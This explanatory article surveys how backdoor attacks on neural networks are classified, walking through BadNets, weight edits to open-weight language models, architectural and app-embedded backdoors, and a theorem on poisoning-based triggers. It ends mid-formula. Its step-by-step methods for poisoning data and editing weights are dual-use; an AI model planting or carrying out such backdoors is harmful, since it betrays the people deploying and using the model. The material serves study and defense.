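# How Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks Are Classified: Attacker Capability, Attack Stage and Triggered Behavior

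## What is a neural network backdoor, and what can be classified about it?

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behavior that an attacker puts into the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern or condition the attacker has chosen. On other inputs the model works as its owner expects. Many authors call backdoors "trojans". The behavior that the trigger sets off is the payload. In an image classifier the payload is usually a wrong label, but in a language model it can be more elaborate. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the closing report of a US intelligence research program, describes triggers that make language models write code with security holes.

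Attackers can install a backdoor in several ways. Survey authors and standards bodies have proposed competing schemes for classifying these methods, and most of the schemes refer to the steps of making and using a model.

### From data to a working model

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. Its architecture determines which operations happen in which order. The numbers inside those operations are called weights, and they usually start out random. To train the network, a program runs examples through it, computes a "loss" that measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

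Two steps come before training. In data collection, the developer gathers examples, often from the internet or outside contributors. In labeling, people or programs attach the correct answer to each one. The developer keeps some labeled examples out of training and uses them afterwards to test the model.

The developer then releases the model, either by publishing the weights for download or by keeping them and selling access over the internet. In the adaptation stage, somebody else trains the released model a little further on a smaller dataset of their own. Engineers call this fine-tuning, or transfer learning when the new task differs from the old one. Someone then deploys the model in a product, and in use it receives inputs from the outside world. Language models go through the same sequence with more training in the middle, typically a long pre-training phase on internet text and then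 shorter phases on example answers and human preferences.

One organization rarely does all of this. In 2017, training a large image network could take weeks on many processors, and *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described how users handed the job to cloud companies or downloaded a finished model instead. The work has since been divided further. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, notes that different parties often handle data collection, training, deployment and application development for generative models. Every handover gives someone a chance to change something that the next party will not check.

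### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company wants a classifier that recognizes ten kinds of traffic sign. It collects 50,000 training images, 5,000 of each kind. An attacker who supplies part of the data picks 500 images that don't show a speed-limit sign. The attacker pastes a small yellow sticker onto the sign in each image and changes the label to "speed limit". The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, is 500 out of 50,000, or 1%.

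The company trains on the whole set without knowing any of this. For the 49,500 untouched images, the way to reduce the loss is to recognize signs. For the other 500 it is to respond to the sticker, since the sticker is the only thing those images share that goes with the label "speed limit". The finished network does both. (Because the attacker changed the labels, this is dirty-label poisoning; clean-label poisoning leaves every label true to its image.)

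Two measurements describe the result, and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) gives their usual definitions. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of test images that receive the attacker's label once they carry the trigger. Suppose the company has 10,000 test images, 1,000 of each kind. To measure the attack success rate, someone who knows the trigger pastes the sticker onto the 9,000 images that do not show speed-limit signs.

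| | Honestly trained model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images labeled correctly | 9,520 of 10,000 (95.2%) | 9,500 of 10,000 (95.0%) |
| Stickered images labeled "speed limit" | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 8,820 of 9,000 (98%) |

An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows which images were counted and which ones the attacker meant the trigger to work on. If the 1,000 real speed-limit signs were included, correct answers on them would count as successes for the attacker, and a model with no backdoor would score about 10%. Including images the trigger wasn't meant to affect can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Reese and colleagues built many models whose triggers work on only one kind of object. If the sticker affected only stop signs and made the model classify 980 of the 1,000 as speed-limit signs, the attack success rate would be 98% measured on stop signs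 and about 11% measured on all 9,000 images.

### Why a clean test does not reveal the backdoor

The company's own test produces only the first row of the table, and usually only the right-hand figure, because the company has no version of its model without the backdoor for comparison. It sees 95.0% accuracy and is satisfied. Even if it had that version, the two scores would differ by only 20 images in 10,000, or 0.2 percentage points. At that accuracy and test size, the score varies by about that much depending on which images happen to be in the test set.

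More clean test images would not reveal the backdoor, because two models can agree on every clean image and still differ completely on images with a sticker. To find the backdoor by testing, the company would have to try the right sticker without knowing its color or position, or even that a sticker is involved. The attacker also has a reason to choose an unusual trigger. According to the NIST glossary compiled by Vassilev and colleagues, an effective trojan's trigger must be rare in normal operation, or ordinary users will run into it and become suspicious.

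There is a mathematical version of the same point. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyze a network small enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron that separates two classes of points. Each class forms a bell-shaped cloud around its own center. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a trigger of strength α, and gives them the other class's label. After training,

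clean accuracy = Φ(S) + O(π²),

where S measures how far apart the two clouds lie relative to their spread, Φ is the normal distribution function, and Φ(S) is the accuracy of the best possible clean classifier. The important feature is a missing term: nothing in the formula is proportional to π itself. The poisoned points do move the boundary between the classes, but what one class loses in accuracy the other gains, and the two effects cancel until the much smaller π² terms. The attack success rate has no such cancellation. In the simplest version of the model it rises in direct proportion to π, and faster for a stronger trigger. So when the attacker poisons only a little of the data, the effect on triggered inputs is large compared with the effect on the clean test.

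In the same analysis, an attacker who poisons fewer examples needs a stronger, more visible trigger. If the model's internal features stay fixed during training, poisoning 100 times fewer examples requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the features adapt to the data, as they do in modern networks, the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. The analysis covers a single neuron, which is far simpler than a commercial model, but Seddik and Seddik found the same ordering in experiments on four datasets, three of them standard image collections.

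### BadNets

The invented attack is a simplified copy of a real one. Gu and colleagues published the field's standard example in 2017, and researchers still use their name for a backdoored network, "BadNet". Gao and colleagues trace an earlier neural network backdoor to 2013 and credit another group with a concurrent attack in 2017.

Their first target was a network that reads handwritten digits. The triggers were a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner of the image. They checked that this corner was always dark in the original images, so that no ordinary digit would set off the backdoor. Then they added triggered copies of training images with false labels and retrained the network. In one variant, the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one up. The network trained without the backdoor made errors on 0.50% of clean images and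 the backdoored one on 0.48%, so a customer, who could test only on clean images, would have found the backdoored network very slightly more accurate. On triggered images, it gave the attackers' label more than 99% of the time.

The group then tested the attack on traffic signs, using a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored network labeled more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean images stayed within about three percentage points of that of a network without the backdoor. The group also photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

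In another variant, the sticker was meant to produce any wrong label. The backdoored network's accuracy on stickered signs was 1.3%. But stickers also lowered the accuracy of a network without the backdoor, from 90% to 82%, presumably because a sticker hides part of the sign. The comparison therefore needs a network without the backdoor, to show how much of the drop the sticker causes by itself.

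Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives when a network is adapted to a new task. They took a backdoored network for American signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, while a network adapted from a clean American one scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor survived in a weaker form, lowering accuracy on triggered signs but no longer producing a label of the attacker's choice. To strengthen it, the researchers multiplied the weights feeding the neurons in the American network that responded to the trigger. With a factor of 20, accuracy on triggered Swedish signs dropped to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean ones also dropped, to 68.3%, which a customer might well notice.

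### Four questions about one attack

By that point, a single paper had presented attacks that used altered data and altered weights, aimed at one label and at any wrong label, and targeted both the first buyer of a model and a later one. Anyone classifying backdoors has to specify which of these differences they are sorting by. Four questions cover most of the classification schemes in the literature.

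Backdoor attacks can be classified in four ways. The first is by what the attacker changes. Reese and colleagues name the training data, the weights and the architecture; others add the training code. The second is by who is in a position to make the change, which depends on what the attacker can see and, separately, what the attacker can alter. The third is by the step in the model's life at which the change happens. Gao and colleagues find that attackers can act at every step except testing. The fourth is by what the model does when the trigger appears and which inputs are affected.

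All four questions can be answered for every attack. The table gives the answers for the invented example, the BadNets attack on digits, and DFBA, which needs no training data and is one of ten attacks compared in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026).

| Question | Invented sticker attack | BadNets, digits | DFBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker change? | 500 training images and their labels | Training images and labels, sometimes training settings | The trained model itself |
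| Who can do it? | A supplier of data | Whoever trains the model for the user | Someone with access to the finished model |
| When? | Data collection and labeling | Training | After training |
| With what effect? | A stickered sign becomes "speed limit" | A marked digit becomes another digit | A triggered input gets the attacker's label |

Attacks with the same answer in one row can differ in the others. All ten attacks in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* have the same payload, a label the attacker chooses, but five require control of only some training data, four also require control of the training process, and DFBA works on a finished model. The rows do constrain one another somewhat. For example, an attacker who can only supply data cannot change the network's architecture.

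This is also why two groups of researchers can put the same attack in different categories and both be right. Gao and colleagues classify BadNets under outsourced training because the attacker is the company doing the training. Vassilev and colleagues list it as a poisoning attack because the backdoor gets in through the data.

A threat model states what researchers assume about the attacker's goals, knowledge and control, and about what the defender can see and do. In *BadNets*, a user sends a training set and a network structure to the attacker, who trains the network and sends back its weights. The attacker can do anything during training but cannot alter the structure, and has never seen the images on which the user will test the network. The user accepts the network if its accuracy on those images reaches a set threshold. The attacker must therefore preserve clean accuracy and hide the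 backdoor in the weights, since an extra trigger-detecting module would show up in the structure.

Other threat models give the defender less to work with. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), the attacker may poison data, manipulate training or modify the weights. The defender has no images to test with, clean or triggered, and so cannot run the accuracy check that the BadNets user relied on. The defender can only send inputs to the last part of the network and use the output scores to try to decide whether the model has a backdoor and which label it favors.

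A defender's options depend heavily on what came from outside. In *Backdoor Learning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) compare a developer who uses an outside dataset with one who hands training to an outside platform. The first can search the data and remove suspicious examples before training. The second has no control over the data the platform uses, but can still retrain the returned model on a small clean set to try to weaken any backdoor.

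## How do the major surveys divide backdoor attacks?

The major surveys distinguish backdoor attacks by mostly the same properties, but they differ in which property they put first. That choice determines which attacks are grouped together and which defenses seem relevant.

### Dividing by point of access

In 2020, Gao and colleagues divided backdoor attacks into six "attack surfaces", each combining a stage of the machine learning pipeline with the capabilities an attacker has there. They complained that some published defenses relied on unrealistic assumptions about what a defender could do, and that nobody had sorted attacks systematically by the attacker's capabilities.

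In code poisoning, the attacker puts malicious code into a software library that other people use for training. One such attack changes the code that computes the loss so that it creates triggered inputs during training and also trains the network to perform a hidden task. The attacker never sees the data, the model or the results. In one demonstration, the main task was counting the faces in a photograph, and the hidden task was recognizing particular people.

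In the outsourcing setting, the main one in BadNets, an outside company trains the network. In a pretrained-model attack, the attacker publishes a network for others to adapt. Users usually keep its early layers, which extract general features, and replace the last ones, so the attacker hides the backdoor in the layers they keep.

A data-collection attacker contributes examples to a dataset but has no control over training. People may inspect the examples, so the attacker has a reason to make each label match its image. One method exploits the resizing of images before training by using a picture that shows a sheep at full size but a wolf after the software shrinks it.

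In collaborative learning, many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. The usual form is federated learning, in which a server sends out the current model, participants train it on their own data and return updated copies, and the server combines the copies. A malicious participant can poison its own data or tamper with the copy it returns. In one attack, a single participant in a single round gave the shared model a backdoor with a 100% success rate, although the backdoor weakened as training continued.

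A post-deployment attacker tampers with a model that is already in use. A program on the same server can exploit a memory fault called rowhammer to flip individual bits of the stored weights. One group calculated that flipping 84 bits out of 88 million would backdoor an image network, but did not carry out the flips in real memory.

Gao and colleagues compare the six surfaces by what the attacker can reach and how well the attacks work:

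| Surface | Architecture and weights | Training data | Choice of trigger | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code poisoning | No access (black-box) | No access | Malicious code makes triggered inputs during training | High |
| Outsourcing | Full access (white-box) | Full access | Free | Very high |
| Pretrained models | Partial access (grey-box); the customer's later changes are out of reach | Usually a small set for the customer's task | Usually computed to strengthen the attack | Medium |
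| Data collection | Partial access (grey-box); some attacks require knowing the architecture | The attacker's own contributions | Poisoned examples must get past inspection | Medium |
| Collaborative learning | Full access (white-box) | Data of the malicious participants | Set by the malicious participants | High |
| Post-deployment | Full access (white-box) | A few test examples | Usually computed | Medium |

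The success ratings are qualitative and cover papers on different tasks, so attacks rated "medium" can differ a lot. One attack on pretrained models succeeded 90 to 100% of the time, but only on a few inputs the attacker had picked in advance. Another attack's success rate fell to almost zero when the customer retrained more of the network's layers. The table also doesn't show how hard each attack is to set up. A code-poisoning attacker needs no access to the model or the data, but does need to get malicious code into a library that victims use.

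The classification is most useful for helping a defender decide where to look for an attack. Gao and colleagues consider inspecting the training data before use an option only against data-collection attacks, because other attackers are unlikely to let the defender see poisoned examples. Likewise, checking a model before release cannot reveal changes that an attacker later makes to it in memory.

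The six classes overlap. Gao and colleagues list BadNets under both outsourcing and pretrained models. They discuss a well-known "Trojan attack" under pretrained models, but concede that it does not strictly target transfer learning and belongs to some extent under outsourcing. In this attack, the attacker downloads a published network, reconstructs stand-ins for the missing training data, and computes a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons. The attacker then retrains some of the layers and redistributes the network, expecting people to use it unchanged. If someone adapts it to a new task, the trigger still makes the model less accurate, but the attacker can no longer choose the label.

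Some of this overlap comes from combining attack stage and attacker capability in one label. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a useful taxonomy must keep the attack surface separate from the attacker's capability.

Li and colleagues describe only three points of access: a user may adopt someone else's dataset, training platform or finished model. A dataset supplier can change only the data. A platform can also change the training procedure, but not the structure of the network. A model supplier can change everything except what happens to inputs before they reach the model, so the user can still filter inputs. The user can also repair the weights if the supplier hands over the model files instead of selling access online.

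The three scenarios are ordered by what the attacker can do, so any attack open to a dataset supplier is also open to a platform or a model supplier. Gao and colleagues' six surfaces do not all fit this order. A rowhammer attacker, for example, supplies nothing to the victim and so falls under none of the three scenarios.

### Dividing by whether the attacker poisons training

Li and colleagues use those scenarios only as background. They object to surveys that classify attacks "simply by the adversary capabilities" and want to sort attacks by the properties of the methods, so that researchers can see each method's limits and design more secure networks. They first separate poisoning-based attacks from non-poisoning-based ones.

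They describe the poisoning-based group with a single formula. Let D be the training set and P the part of it that the attacker poisons. The attacker looks for a trigger and a set of weights that minimize

R_clean(D − P) + λ₁ · R_backdoor(P) + λ₂ · R_visible(P).

R_clean is the share of clean examples that the model gets wrong. R_backdoor is the share of triggered examples that the model doesn't give the attacker's label, and R_visible is the share that a person or a program would recognize as malicious. The two λ values represent how much the attacker cares about each of the last two terms.

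Known attacks correspond to particular settings of λ₁ and λ₂. In BadNets, the attacker picks a fixed trigger and ignores visibility, so λ₂ is zero. λ₁ is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, which is 500/49,500 for the invented sticker attack. Multiplying the expression by 49,500 gives the total number of errors on the 50,000 images, measured against the labels the attacker wants, so the attacker's objective is the same as that of ordinary training on the poisoned set. For an invisible attack, λ₂ is infinite, which rules out any trigger that changes the image by more than a set amount.

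Li and colleagues then divide the poisoning-based attacks by eight further criteria:

| Criterion | Sub-classes |
|---|---|
| Can a person or a program spot the poisoned example? | Visible, invisible |
| If it is invisible, does its label still fit? | Clean-label, poison-label (dirty-label) |
| Did the attacker compute the trigger to make it stronger? | Optimized, non-optimized |
| Is the trigger a meaningful part of the scene? | Semantic, non-semantic |
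| Do all triggered inputs share one trigger? | Sample-agnostic, sample-specific |
| Does making the triggered input involve the physical world? | Physical, digital |
| Do all triggered inputs get the same label? | All-to-one, all-to-all |
| Does the attacker know the training set? | White-box, black-box |

A semantic trigger can activate a backdoor without anyone editing an image. For example, if an attacker gives a false label to every training image of a car with racing stripes, the stripes become the trigger. In the last row, "white-box" means that the attacker knows the training data, whereas Gao and colleagues use the term to mean access to the model.

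The non-poisoning group has two sub-classes. In weights-oriented attacks, the attacker changes a trained model's weights, for instance by searching for small changes that install the backdoor or by flipping bits in memory. In structure-modified attacks, the attacker adds a small malicious network to the model or replaces part of the model with one. Li and colleagues do not apply the eight criteria to this group, although most would make sense there. For example, an attacker who edits weights also has to choose between a visible and an invisible trigger, and between one target label and several.

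The boundary between the two groups is less clear than their names suggest. Li and colleagues discuss the attack on loss-computing code among the poisoning-based ones, although its attacker never touches the victim's dataset. They also include an attack that changes only the order of the training examples. Their first division therefore depends more on whether the backdoor gets in through training than on whether someone altered the data.

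### Dividing by stage of life

*Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a major general survey, first divides attacks by when they occur in the life cycle of a machine learning system. It covers backdoors together with other ways of making a model misbehave. In the preprint, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) explain that researchers had developed these lines of attack almost independently and that nobody had an overall picture. They chose the life cycle because every line of attack has a place in it.

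The life cycle has five stages: pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference (when the model receives inputs and produces outputs). "Pre-training" here means the period before training when the developer assembles the data, not the long first phase of training a language model. Backdoor attacks that only poison data belong to the pre-training stage, and those in which the attacker controls the training process belong to the training stage. Changes to a finished model's weights belong to the post-training stage, and bit flips belong to deployment.

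Wu and colleagues also give the different attacks a common definition with three conditions. The attacker's changes must be hard to notice, the model's predictions on ordinary inputs must still agree with human judgment, and its predictions on the attacker's inputs must conflict with it. The first condition can mean a small change to an example or to the weights, depending on what the attacker alters.

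This arrangement splits Li and colleagues' poisoning-based group in two, according to whether the attacker controls training. Current experimental papers, including *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* and *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, use the same divisions in their threat models.

Wu and colleagues reserve "backdoor attack" for attacks through data and training, and they call changes to a finished model "weight attacks". Some weight attacks install a trigger, and both Gao and colleagues and Li and colleagues count those as backdoors. A reader who looks only at the backdoor chapters of Wu and colleagues' survey would miss them.

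### Using several axes at once

Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, classify both attacks and defenses along the same five axes, rather than first dividing attacks by a single criterion. This shows which defenses could plausibly counter which attacks. For instance, filtering the training data works against many attacks that combine visible patches with false labels, but not against attacks that alter the model's weights directly. To counter those, the defender needs records of where the model came from and checks on the model file.

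The first axis is the stage at which the attacker injects the backdoor, whether by poisoning the dataset, modifying the model or acting at inference. The second is the type of trigger, which may be a patch, a faint blend, a meaningful object or a transformation of the whole image. The third is the labeling strategy, either dirty-label or clean-label. The fourth is the target task, which may be classification, object detection, segmentation (labeling every pixel) or video analysis.

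The remaining axis, "representation stage", concerns how the backdoor appears inside the network. An ordinary patch moves the network's internal features for triggered images into the region occupied by the target class. An instance-specific attack gives every image a different trigger, so a defender searching for one repeated pattern finds nothing. Other attackers tamper with particular neurons or weights, or spread the effect over many layers, for example by warping the whole image very slightly.

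Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge that one attack may belong under several headings, which is reasonable when the headings are on different axes. But some attacks appear twice on the same axis. Their survey gives the Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack, whose attacker trains a generator to make a new trigger for each image, as an example of both dataset poisoning and inference-time injection. The attacker does both, but the backdoor gets into the model only during training. The survey also puts federated attacks under "post-training" modification, although participants send their doctored copies of the model while training is still going on.

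The axes are also less independent than intended, since tampering with neurons is both a way of installing a backdoor and a category of representation. The fifth axis is the defender's access to the model and data in the survey's section on threat models, but the target task in its review of attacks.

Surveys of narrower fields adapt the axes to their subject. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) covers models that learn by comparing examples, such as images and their captions. It classifies attacks along four dimensions, including attack stage, target domain and attack objective. Its "stage" dimension separates centralized pre-training from federated learning, which differ more in who does the training than in when the attack happens.

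### An older model: hardware Trojans

Computer chips had a similar problem before neural networks did. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit, and specialists had published taxonomies of these changes by 2010. In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Clements and Lao (2018) describe a hardware Trojan as having a trigger and a payload, terms now used for neural networks. The trigger rarely occurs, so an infected chip passes its normal tests.

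Early work on backdoors drew explicitly on the idea of hardware Trojans. In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) considered a company that buys a trained network from a vendor, much as chip designers buy ready-made circuit blocks. They wrote that neural Trojans "are analogous to hardware Trojans", since both activate only in rare conditions. *PoTrojan* (2018) compares a few malicious neurons in a large network to a few malicious transistors on a large chip.

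Liu and colleagues also explained where the analogy fails. Users tolerate occasional mistakes from a neural network, so a wrong output is weak evidence of tampering. The buyer of a network also has no equivalent of the trusted "golden" chip that a chip tester may have for comparison.

The hardware classifications closely match those in the later surveys. *ATTRITION* (2022) sorts hardware Trojans by insertion phase (design, fabrication or packaging), design level of the change, and how the Trojan activates. *TrojanLoC* (2025) adds four kinds of effect: changed function, leaked information, denial of service and degraded performance. Insertion phase corresponds to the injection stage of a neural backdoor, activation to the trigger type, and effect to the payload.

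The borrowing of the basic analogy is well documented, but the only evidence that the surveys' axes were borrowed is resemblance. People might well classify attacks by stage for any product that many parties handle. Gao and colleagues take their stages from the machine learning pipeline, which includes data collection, a step with no obvious equivalent in chip-making.

Clements and Lao combined the two fields in an attack that is hard to place in most of the surveys' categories. Earlier taxonomies of attacks on neural networks recognized a training phase and an application phase, and Clements and Lao added a production phase between them. Their attacker works in the supply chain of a chip that contains a trained network. By altering the circuits of an average of 0.03% of the neurons in one layer, the attacker made the chip give a chosen label to a chosen input, with no other effect detectable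 on the test data. Because the attacker does not poison data or change the weights, and acts before deployment, the attack does not fit easily into any of Gao and colleagues' six surfaces.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | First cut | Other axes | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Attack surface, combining stage and capability | Source classes affected; number of triggers and target labels; trigger size, shape, position and transparency | Tampering during chip production; a separate axis for capability |
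| Li and colleagues | Poisoning-based or not | Eight criteria for poisoning; weights or structure for the rest | The eight criteria for non-poisoning attacks; a scenario for attackers who supply nothing |
| Wu and colleagues | Stage in the life cycle | Stealth, normal behavior on ordinary inputs, misbehavior on the attacker's inputs | Defenses, which have a separate survey; a single class for all backdoors |
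| Abbasi and colleagues | None; five parallel axes | Injection stage, trigger type, labeling, representation, target task | Models outside computer vision; a consistent place for the defender's access |
| *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* | None; four parallel dimensions | Include attack stage, target domain and objective | Other ways of training |
| Hardware Trojans, in *ATTRITION* | None; three parallel attributes | Insertion phase, design level, activation | Training data; the type of effect, which *TrojanLoC* covers |

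## Why separate data poisoning from direct changes to a model?

Most of the schemes in the previous section separate attacks that work through the training data from attacks that change the model directly. The two leave different evidence, because a poisoned dataset contains the altered examples, while an edited model can come with a clean dataset or none. Whether they differ in more than the evidence they leave depends on how information about the trigger reaches the model.

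### Poisoning the training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters some examples and the developer's own training does the rest. Let D be the honest training set, P the examples the attacker picks, T the operation that adds the trigger to an input, and t the label the attacker wants. In the standard attack, the developer unknowingly trains on

D′ = (D − P) ∪ {(T(x), t) for each example (x, y) in P}.

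Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write ordinary training as a search for the weights θ that minimize the average loss L over n examples. With the poisoned set it becomes

θ* = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ L(x, y, θ), summed over the examples in D′.

Only the dataset differs from honest training.

This is a dirty-label attack, like the invented sticker example. The false labels make the model rely on the trigger, but they also reveal the attack to anyone who inspects the data. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 images in a training set of 50,000, then scored the set with a classifier trained on 1,024 clean images. The poisoned images tended to have a high loss because their labels were wrong. About 20 of them were among the 300 images with the highest loss, whereas a random sample of 300 would have contained fewer than one on average.

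A clean-label attacker takes P only from the class t, so every label is already correct. Adding a trigger to these images and changing nothing else hardly works. When Turner and colleagues tried it, only one target class passed a 50% attack success rate, even at 25% poisoning. A model can classify a picture of a bird labeled "bird" from the bird itself, so learning the trigger helps little.

They solved this by making the bird harder for the model to recognize while keeping it obvious to a person. Training adjusts the weights most in response to examples the model gets wrong, so a difficult image makes the model rely more on anything else that predicts the label, and the trigger is easy to learn. The researchers either used an image generator to blend a picture slightly toward another class or made small pixel changes that caused errors in a separate model. Both methods produced working backdoors.

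Clean-label attacks are usually considered harder to carry out. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), they need a higher poisoning rate and still succeed less often. The difficulty varies, though. Abbasi and colleagues describe a 2023 clean-label attack that succeeded at very small poisoning rates and required only limited knowledge of what the target class looks like.

Some clean-label attacks also keep the visible trigger out of the training set. In one that Li and colleagues describe, the attacker subtly alters a correctly labeled image until the network's internal features for it are close to those for an image with the trigger. An inspector sees neither a false label nor a visible trigger, because the altered pixels contain the information about the trigger.

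### Editing the weights

Direct modification starts from a finished model. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tried to edit backdoors into 18 publicly downloadable language models with 124 million to 31 billion weights, or parameters. The attacker chooses a trigger and a target output. A program then estimates which weights, if changed, would most increase the chance of that output after the trigger, adjusts them slightly and repeats.

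The attack worked best on the model Phi-2. The program took 300 steps, or five and a half minutes, to make the model write a short marker word in response to the trigger. It changed about 0.0002% of the parameters, or roughly 5,600 out of 2.78 billion. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original's at every position Tanveer checked.

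The attack was less successful on other models. In the main runs, 8 of the 18 models produced the exact target. Two more did so when Tanveer allowed larger changes, and another did with three of four triggers in a follow-up test. Some of the remaining runs were incomplete, so they do not establish that those models are immune. Success also depended on the payload. Phi-2 never produced a longer output formatted as a tool-use request, even after 10,000 steps.

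Some successful edits clearly damaged the model. Phi-4-mini produced the marker word, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from about 33 to 10,894 on the eight prompts. Of the six models Tanveer checked this way, only Phi-2 stayed within the study's limit for changes in ordinary behavior.

The edit to Phi-2 was still easy to see with the original weights. When Tanveer compared the two versions row by row, the most heavily altered row was 226 standard deviations above the average change. Legitimate fine-tuning can also produce anomalies, so this kind of difference does not prove tampering, and many users have no trusted original to compare. Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without one. In a test on 22 models, it labeled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and labeled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious".

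Bit flips in memory and malicious compilers, which belong to later stages of a model's life, also change a model without poisoned data.

### Adding to the structure

An attacker can also leave the existing weights alone and add something to the network. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, attacked models already installed in phone apps, where the weights are frozen and the attacker has no training data. They converted the model file back into a graph of operations and inserted a small network that detects the trigger, followed by a switch:

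output = m · a + (1 − m) · b.

Here b is the original model's answer, a is the attacker's, and m is 1 if the detector finds the trigger and 0 otherwise. In tests with photographs from 30 users, the trigger worked 93.5% of the time. The addition lowered the accuracy of five standard models by at most 1.4% and delayed their answers by less than two milliseconds. Of 116 apps from Google's app store, 54 contained a model that the researchers could easily have replaced.

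The DeepPayload detector is a trained network, but Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* that a backdoor needs no trained part. They added a connection that carries the raw image to a late layer of the network. Fixed arithmetic on this connection produces a large number when the image contains a small black-and-white checkerboard, and a number close to zero otherwise. The large number overwhelms the network's own signals. The connection has no weights, so training cannot change it. A developer who copies the published code, starts from random weights and trains on clean data still ends up with the backdoor.

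The researchers compared this attack with BadNets, which poisons data, and with an earlier method of editing weights by hand. They tested each attack when the user runs the delivered model, fine-tunes it on new data, or keeps only the architecture and trains it from scratch. The first test used images from ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. A network without a backdoor scored 77.8% on images with the trigger.

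| Attack | Where the backdoor is | Accuracy on triggered images, as delivered | After fine-tuning | After training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Weights, through poisoned data | 10.1% | Fades slowly | Gone |
| Handcrafted edits | Weights, directly | 19.6% | Gone after one pass through the data | Gone |
| Architectural backdoor | Structure | 10.0% | Remains | Remains |

In the last column, the poisoning attack and the weight edits fall into the same group because discarding the weights removes both backdoors. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) finds the same contrast between weights and structure across several studies. For a user who wants to know whether retraining will help, that distinction is more useful than the one between poisoning and direct changes.

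Architectural backdoors also have limits. The version that Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested makes the network give wrong answers, but the attacker cannot choose which ones, because the added signal affects all output classes alike. It also needs a direct path from the input toward the output, and a defender can reject any architecture that has one. Such paths are harder to spot in networks designed by automated search, because these often look irregular.

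### A theorem about labels

The practical reason to separate data poisoning from direct modification is that defenders look for them in different places. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a mathematical reason, although it divides the attacks slightly differently.

If a trigger is one fixed word, a defender can block it with a filter. But a rule based on writing style matches an unlimited number of inputs, so an attacker can write a new one whenever the defender blocks the last. The defender then needs to work out the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. An attacker would like that rule to work like a digital signature, so that the attacker can easily produce triggers but nobody else can learn how to from examples.

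Kaneko calls the rule a verifier, V. For any input x, V(x) is 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if it is not. Training counts as poisoning-based if V enters it only through labels. The attacker supplies a sample

S = {(x₁, V(x₁)), …, (xₘ, V(xₘ))},

with inputs drawn at random from the same distribution D on which the backdoor will later have to work. The network's architecture, its settings, its starting weights and every other random choice in training must be independent of V.

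Let Train(S) be the finished model, and let B(Train(S), x) be 1 if the backdoor fires on x and 0 if it does not. The model can fail in two ways. It misses at most a share ε₁ of triggers, and it fires on at most a share ε₀ of other inputs. The lemma says that the function

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is an efficient learner of V, with

Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁).

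The function h depends on V only through the labeled sample, as learning from examples requires. Training the model and checking whether the backdoor fires are both efficient. Because h errs exactly when the backdoored model does, weighting the model's error rates on triggers and on other inputs by how often each occurs gives the bound.

A defender who has m labeled examples of their own from the same distribution can run the same training procedure on them and get a model that recognizes the attacker's triggers about as well as the attacker's model does. If no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, the attacker's training cannot learn it either, and the backdoor does not work. So a poisoning attacker cannot install a working rule that is impossible to reconstruct.

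A secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is part of the model's input, a defender with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the lemma applies.

This argument depends largely on the definition, because if the rule can enter a model only through labeled examples, the model has to learn it from them. The argument's practical value depends on how many real attacks fit the definition and whether defenders can get the examples.

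### The experiments

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the payload was a fixed sentence. Both trigger rules had the form

V(x) = 1 if (w · x mod 1,024) ≥ 512, and 0 otherwise,

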